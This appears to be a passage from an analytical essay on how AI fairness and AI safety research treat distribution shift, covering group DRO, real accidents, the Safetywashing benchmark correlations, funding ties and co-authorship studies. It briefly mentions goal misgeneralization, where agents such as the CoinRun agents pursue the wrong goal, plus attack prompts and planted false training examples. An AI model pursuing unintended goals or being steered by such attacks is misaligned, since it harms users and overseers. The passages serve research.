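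They describe five traps that follow from this mistake. The framing trap is to analyse too small a part of the system. Their example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose it recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows those recommendations but also detains five people in group A and 15 in group B whom the tool would have released. The detention rates are then 25% and 35%. The judge's decisions don't change the tool's error rates, so neither a worst-group loss nor a check of the tool's recommendations would reveal the difference in detention rates.

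The portability trap bears most directly on distribution shift. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a tool that is fair in one court may be unfair in another. Selbst and colleagues object that methods for adapting a model to new data represent context "merely as shifts in the joint distribution of features and labels". They give an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa. Its designers had assumed a different standard for electrical connections, which an engineer could describe as a change in inputs. But they had also not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people would pay for electricity, and a data set about the equipment would probably not have recorded either.

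The formalism trap is to reduce fairness to a formula. American law forbids an employer to fire someone because of her race but allows the employer to fire her for a legitimate reason. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on outcomes can't tell them apart. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and their views change. Selbst and colleagues argue that fixing one definition in code means taking a side. The remaining traps are to overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of those who use it, and to assume that the best solution must involve technology.

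Developers settle most of these questions before they apply group DRO. They have already decided to build a model and chosen the groups, the loss and which recorded answer counts as correct. These are the choices the critics most want to reopen, and lowering the worst-group loss doesn't help with that.

Technical researchers have mostly responded by limiting their claims. Hashimoto and colleagues had already ruled out using their method for decisions such as loans. They call fairness a fundamentally causal question and say methods like theirs can control only limited aspects of it. They also accept that philosophical criticisms of Rawls apply to their objective, including that it is extremely risk-averse and concerned with an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals.

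Another answer is to include more of the social setting in the mathematical model. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, model users leaving a service that works badly for them, which is one way people respond to a tool. Selbst and colleagues accept that researchers who expand their models this way sometimes capture enough of the social setting to make useful claims. But they object that someone who starts from the technology never gets to ask whether to build it.

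A legal example that Selbst and colleagues use also suggests a more modest role for formulas. Under a guideline in American employment law, a hiring test looks suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. The employer can then show that the test is relevant to the job, and the other side can propose a less discriminatory alternative. Worst-group accuracy could similarly be a reason to investigate a system rather than proof that it is fair.

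### A reply from real accidents

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, applied a similar criticism to the safety agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared the problems in the 2016 agenda with real accidents. The newest works it cites date from 2020, so the argument probably predates 2024.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", although the software's failure to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk sounds like a typical failure on unfamiliar inputs. The car's safety operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior, though they were able to. In an earlier crash in Florida, a Tesla did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the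 sky, and the board named the driver's overreliance on automation among the causes.

Raji and Dobbe point out that these companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected. They think the main question is why the safeguards around the software failed. A safety researcher could point out that, in this crash, a car that had recognized the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. But no developer can train a car for every situation, and working supervision would also help with the next unfamiliar object.

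Their third case involves distribution shift even more clearly. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws prevented the developers from using patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular mutation. American regulators approved it based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases would not be enough to change Watson's recommendations.

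The correct answer for some patients had changed, and only four examples showed it. Giving those examples more weight would not have let a network learn the change reliably, because it can memorize four patients. Doctors could presumably act on so little evidence because they knew why the drug worked.

Raji and Dobbe use this case to illustrate a different problem, how to supervise a system when good feedback is hard to get. They examine three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, but not distributional shift. Their reply therefore omits the problem on which the two fields already shared mathematics, although all three of these cases involved something like distributional shift.

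They ask safety researchers to study how engineers build and maintain systems, to learn from real failures, and to judge accidents by their effects on everyone involved. The last request conflicts with the 2016 agenda, which defines an accident as harm that designers did not intend. If developers saw the error rates in the two-group example and chose model 1 because it had the lower average, group B's errors would not count as an accident under that definition, however much harm they caused.

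Safety researchers also considered institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how competition led Boeing to take shortcuts on the 737 MAX, and they recommend learning from organizations that run nuclear plants and aircraft carriers safely. But they mostly ask for new machine learning tools, because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. The disagreement between the two fields is at least partly about what to ask of technical researchers.

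Dobbe (2025) continued this criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review the evidence on AI risks. The January 2025 edition, which he was answering, lists bias, unreliability and loss of control as kinds of malfunction, so it again groups the two fields' concerns together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also continues the criticism, drawing lessons for responsible AI from sociotechnical disasters, in which technology and organizations fail together. It cites several of Dobbe's papers and work on aviation safety. Its title refers to AUC, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.

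### Whether robustness comes with capability

Some safety researchers have a different doubt about robustness, that it may improve anyway as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Hendrycks, who had led the 2021 agenda, is a co-author.

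For language models, Ren and colleagues combined scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the 26 chat models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and they call anything below 40% low. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability.

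| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that models find hard (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions written to fool earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Photographs altered to attack the model being tested (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Prompts with automatically generated attack text (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Bias in answers to ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Bias in decisions such as loans and scholarships (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |

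More capable models were nearly always more robust on fixed tests, but if anything slightly less robust to attacks. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems that shrink as models become more capable to general progress, and to concentrate on those that will persist. Koh and colleagues, who made WILDS, cite a similar finding from a 2021 paper that Koh, Sagawa and Liang helped write. It reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data.

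This is a good reason not to count a higher score on ImageNet-A as a safety achievement, but a weaker reason to neglect groups. Ren and colleagues did not test WILDS or worst-group accuracy, and a high correlation can hide a persistent disadvantage. For example, three models could have average accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98%, and worst-group accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 100%. From the first model to the third, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the worst group's error rate grows from four times the average error rate to ten times.

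Capability alone did little to improve scores on any of the three main bias benchmarks. Two of them are in the table, and the third had a correlation with capability of 28.5%. By the study's own standard, reducing bias is therefore a more distinct safety goal than performing well on hard photographs. The correlation depends on the test, however, and was 76.8% on BBQ questions that contained enough information to settle the answer, probably because answering them correctly mostly requires reading comprehension.

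The study also found that the two goals in the 2016 agenda relate differently to capability. More capable models performed better on difficult photographs, but their confidence was mostly no better as a guide to whether they were right. The correlation between accuracy and a standard measure of calibration was only 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image models. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary test data, so this doesn't show how reliable a model's confidence is in unfamiliar situations. But it suggests that better speech recognizers alone would not have made the accented-speech experiment unnecessary.

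Hendrycks and colleagues had argued in 2021, before the study existed, that companies have an incentive to make their products fairly robust, because customers notice common failures, but much less incentive to prepare for events no one has experienced. A fixed collection of hard photographs mostly measures robustness to common failures.

Ordinary distribution shift may be the wrong problem for safety research, since Ngo and colleagues argue that better generalization could make goal misgeneralization worse. Ren and colleagues list the distinction between ordinary failures under shift and goal misgeneralization among the common arguments for alignment research, but they distrust such arguments unless someone has measured the difference. They found that scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of whether a chat model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. In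 their view, if the dangerous cases persist in more capable models, such tests fail to capture them.

That criticism applies to the tests but does not refute the distinction. The CoinRun agents would have scored perfectly on a test with the coin in its usual place. Hendrycks and colleagues also show that a safety agenda can include both kinds of failure. They count competent errors as a robustness problem and warn that rare events could lead even a system with good objectives to pursue incorrect goals. Researchers who consider ordinary shift a distraction and those who consider it a starting point disagree mainly about whether methods tested on classifiers will still work on capable agents.

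### Money and people

Even if the agendas kept fairness and safety apart, some of the funding went to a researcher who worked on both. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a grant of $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 for Liang, a professor of computer science, and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. Liang also co-authored the fairness paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, the group DRO paper and WILDS.

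The acknowledgements in the first two papers don't identify the Open Philanthropy award that supported them. The dates and people fit the 2017 grant, so a grant for AI safety probably paid for a well-known paper on fairness. Sagawa and colleagues also had money from the Toyota Research Institute and fellowships from Stanford and Facebook, so funders outside AI safety were interested in group DRO too.

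Some people also had ties to both fields. Amodei and colleagues thank Daniel Dewey for discussions of the 2016 agenda, and he later investigated the Stanford grant for Open Philanthropy. They also thank Chelsea Finn, who later co-wrote WILDS. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship when he wrote the 2021 agenda. These links make it unlikely that the researchers who developed the shared methods hadn't heard of the other field. But they are only a few connections around one university, and co-authorship data are better evidence about the thousands of people who work in either field.

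Open Philanthropy's stated aims were narrower than the research it supported. It wanted to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems and further establish AI safety as a field. It later gave Liang's group $1.5 million with similar aims, hoping to bring more young researchers into alignment. It also gave $330,792 for research by Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". A foundation trying to establish a new field may have had little reason to pay for one shared with fairness researchers, but this is an inference and isn't stated in these grant descriptions.

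A smaller grant did mention both safety and fairness. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to pay for another engineer on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Liang leads HELM, which tests language models for capabilities, safety and fairness. It combines the two concerns in one evaluation, which neither agenda did. But a project can measure safety and fairness with separate tests, and researchers in each field can then read only the scores they care about.

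Hashimoto and colleagues posed as an open question whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to attacks that plant false examples, because such examples can pass for a neglected minority under their method. If this were answered, fairness researchers would learn when they can protect people without knowing who they are, and safety researchers would learn when they can train on rare cases that an adversary might have supplied.

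## What publication and co-authorship data show

A few ties around one university can't show how often researchers in the two fields work together, but two recent studies have counted thousands of papers. Both compare AI safety with AI ethics as a whole, so their evidence about distribution shift is mostly indirect.

### Two camps of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialize in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. Roytburg and Miller kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one term from their lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords.

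On a hand-labelled test set, keyword searches found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assess from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

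Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored exactly 1 count as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the remaining 609, or 9.5%, as mixed. An author's score is the same share, calculated over all their papers together. Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which produced a network of 4,564 people.

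The study found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two authors from the same field. Of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. The study concluded that the two fields are insular and that contact between them depends on a few individuals.

### How much of the pattern chance would produce

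The figure for the top 1% is weaker evidence than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the shortest chains, because people with many co-authors lie on many shortest chains in any network. The actual division into camps accounts for only about five percentage points of the figure.

*What holds AI safety together*, a post by social science PhD students on the forum LessWrong, describes similar concentration within AI safety. The students mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers. Authors with several affiliations made up less than 10% of the network, but more than 60% of the quarter of authors who were most important as go-betweens. So a field can depend on a few people to connect its researchers even if it isn't divided from another field.

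Roytburg and Miller also call the contact between the camps fragile, because the top 1%'s share of the chains fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But those 100 authors were the whole top 1%, so the share had to be zero, as it also was with shuffled labels. Removing 200 authors is more informative. That cut the share of chains running through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%, a drop of 37 points, compared with 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points when they rewired the links at random. By this measure, the real network was no more fragile than the random ones.

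The 83.1% is stronger evidence, because only about half the links would stay within a camp if the camps were equal in size and labels were random. But it is not obvious what the figure counts, because Roytburg and Miller also report that only 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own camp. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between camps counts once in the total but lowers both camps' figures. For every 100 links between camps, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a camp.

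This calculation uses only two categories, yet 51.0% of the authors in the network are mixed. The calculation must have included them, because every link between the camps involves a mixed author. Co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both of their scores, so an author with only pure safety papers can't have written anything with an author who has only pure ethics papers. The calculation presumably assigned each mixed author to whichever side supplied more of their keywords.

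The measure is also partly circular, because the papers that link two authors also help determine their labels. Suppose every author writes two papers, each with a different co-author, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. A second coin toss assigns authors with one paper of each kind to a camp. If two people write a safety paper together, each has a 50% chance that their other paper is also about safety, and therefore a 75% chance of being placed in the safety camp. The two land in the same camp 62.5% of the time (9/16 + 1/16), although nobody prefers their own camp. Shuffling the labels would give about 50%, because it breaks the connection between labels and papers.

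The real figure is also well above 62.5%, so the separation is probably real, but the comparison with shuffled labels exaggerates it. A comparison with other pairs of specialties, such as privacy and computer vision, would also help, because people mostly write papers with others who work on the same subject, and nobody would expect subjects to be randomly distributed across a network of researchers.

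The large number of mixed authors is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% as links between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But it doesn't mean that half of these researchers work in both fields, because a single abstract can make its author mixed. For example, an abstract about making a model easier to understand might use both "interpretability", which is on the safety list, and "transparency", which is on the ethics list. If each of an author's papers has a 9.5% chance of being mixed, the author's chance of having at least one mixed paper is 18% after two papers and 39% after five.

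Another test measures how many pairs of authors are connected through a given number of co-authorship links. The table gives the preprint's results.

| Links allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller point out that 16.9% is below the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is lower still, so within five links an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another randomly chosen ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to form a looser network, perhaps because they work in smaller teams, and this lowers the figure for mixed pairs as well. Mixed pairs are the least connected only at three links. At seven, the difference between mixed pairs and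 the average for pairs within a camp is not statistically significant. The data therefore fit a shortage of direct collaboration between the camps better than a wide separation.

### How the keywords sort papers on distribution shift

The safety list includes "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness". The ethics list includes "algorithmic fairness", "group fairness" and "disparate impact". Neither list includes "subpopulation shift", "domain generalization" or "worst-group accuracy". The table shows how the scoring would treat four imaginary abstracts if it counts only exact phrases and the abstracts contain no other keywords.

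| Subject of the paper | Phrases in the abstract | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness under shift | "algorithmic fairness", "distributional shift" | 0.5 | Mixed |
| Fairness under shift | "algorithmic fairness", "distribution shift" | 0 | Pure ethics |
| A benchmark like WILDS | "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution" | 1 | Pure safety |
| Training for the worst-off group | "distribution shift", "worst-group accuracy" | None | Not included |

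The first two papers could be identical except that one says "distribution shift" and the other says "distributional shift". Many researchers use "distribution shift", so a good deal of work on fairness under shift may count as pure ethics, even if it draws heavily on robustness research. The same work would count as a bridge to AI safety if it used "distributional shift", even if its authors had never read a safety paper.

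The second filter might exclude the benchmark, because the language model's instructions rule out papers about a dataset that make no new contribution to ethics or safety. But the instructions also define AI safety as the technical work of making advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", which a model could easily apply to a benchmark of unfamiliar hospitals. If the paper gets through, people who study tumour images or wildlife photographs are counted as safety researchers. The network then shows a link between ethics and safety when fairness researchers work with them, and a divide when they seldom do, although the actual link or divide is between ethics and general machine learning.

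Moving the three robustness terms to a neutral list would make the first paper pure ethics and remove the benchmark from the results. A few doubtful keywords would probably make little difference among thousands of papers on most topics, but they largely determine which field a paper on distribution shift is assigned to. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that defining the fields differently could give different results. The students who mapped the 200 safety papers avoided keywords for this reason and chose the papers by hand, but this makes their network sensitive to their choices. One commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by a few training programmes and research groups would more than double the collection.

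### Distribution shift as a topic in both literatures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers are about rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organizations and individual researchers.

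The researchers listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of them then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels. To find overlaps, they looked for ethics papers that fitted a label from the safety list and safety papers that fitted one from the ethics list. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields address, including data distribution shift. The others are unexplainable systems, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented data and malicious use.

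Within the shared category, safety papers mostly address loss of performance, while ethics papers often address loss of fairness. Label counts also suggest that distribution shift is a major subject in safety research and a minor one in ethics research. On the ethics side, the label for fairness that reverses under shifts or outliers appears about 30 times, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. On the safety side, "data distribution shifts" appears 119 times and "out-of-distribution inputs" 140 times. Among remedies, "fairness under distribution shift" appears 78 times and "out-of-distribution generalization" 217 times. These counts can't be added up because a paper can have several labels.

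The two fields also use different words. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that "out-of-distribution" is typical of safety papers and rare in ethics papers, and that "robustness" is also more common in safety papers. A keyword search for "out-of-distribution" will therefore find mostly safety papers, even though both fields study the topic.

By leaving out general machine learning conferences, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh probably made ethics research look less technical, and less concerned with distribution shift, than it is. AIES and FAccT are the main conferences for AI ethics, but many technical papers on fairness appear at the general conferences. After filtering, Roytburg and Miller had 1,349 papers from AIES and FAccT and 2,959 pure ethics papers in total, so at least 1,610 of the pure ethics papers, more than half, appeared elsewhere. Those papers are the most likely to contain theorems about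 covariate shift or experiments with group DRO.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection is broad in comparison. The organizations include Google Research, Meta and the Canadian institute Mila, which do much general machine learning research. Although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that did not focus on safety, one of their examples of a robustness method is a fuzzy algorithm for unsupervised learning. Some of the difference between the fields may therefore come from comparing two ethics conferences with machine learning at large.

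Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found signs that the literatures are converging. They turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity between each year's ethics and safety papers. Similarity has risen over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. They caution that the recent part of the rise may come from AI writing tools, which make the style of scientific papers more uniform. A shared subject, such as chatbots, could also make the abstracts more similar, even if researchers in each field don't read the other's work.

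### What a citation study would add

Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that safety and ethics researchers write fewer papers with each other than their shared topics would suggest, but they can't show why. The co-authorship network would look much the same if separate conferences and funders kept the two groups apart, if the groups disagreed about which harms matter, or if most researchers worked with nearby colleagues. Roytburg and Miller conclude from the fields' overlapping themes that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but people can study the same topic and still disagree about what is wrong with it.

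The studies also don't show whether ideas spread between the two fields. Ramesh and colleagues could adapt group DRO to language models by reading about it, without writing a paper with its inventors. Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship does not capture this kind of influence. They decided against using citation data because citations are a noisy sign of how researchers received a work. *What holds AI safety together*, a paper by students, also considered citations, but found it hard to adjust for papers' ages in a fast-moving field or to tell whether a citation was approving.

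These problems are more manageable for a single topic, but nobody appears to have published a citation study of research on distribution shift. A good one might proceed as follows:

1. Collect papers by topic, using every common name for shift, and add the papers that they cite and that cite them.
2. Remove the words for shift from each abstract, and have readers label the paper's main concern as unequal treatment, dangerous behaviour or general performance.
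3. Count the citations between the three kinds of paper in each direction, and compare them with what one would expect from the number of earlier papers of each kind.
4. Read a sample of the citing passages to see whether the researchers used a method or result, or only mentioned the paper in a list.

Suppose that 10% of earlier papers on distribution shift concern dangerous behaviour, 10% unequal treatment and 80% general performance. A fairness paper that cites 20 of them regardless of topic would cite two safety papers on average. If fairness papers actually average 0.2 safety papers and 15 general ones, and safety papers likewise cite many general papers and few fairness ones, researchers in both fields are learning from general machine learning and hardly at all from each other. If fairness papers cite close to two safety papers, ideas are passing between the fields even though their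 researchers don't write papers together.

Fairness researchers seem to read general machine learning research, judging by the few relevant reference lists. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* cites WILDS and work on domain generalization. Mukherjee and colleagues write that bias and distribution shift "are often considered separate problems", but point to recent work that traces many cases of bias to shifts. They also take the concept of subpopulation shift from research on domain adaptation. Neither example shows that fairness researchers also read the safety literature on goal misgeneralization or rare catastrophes.
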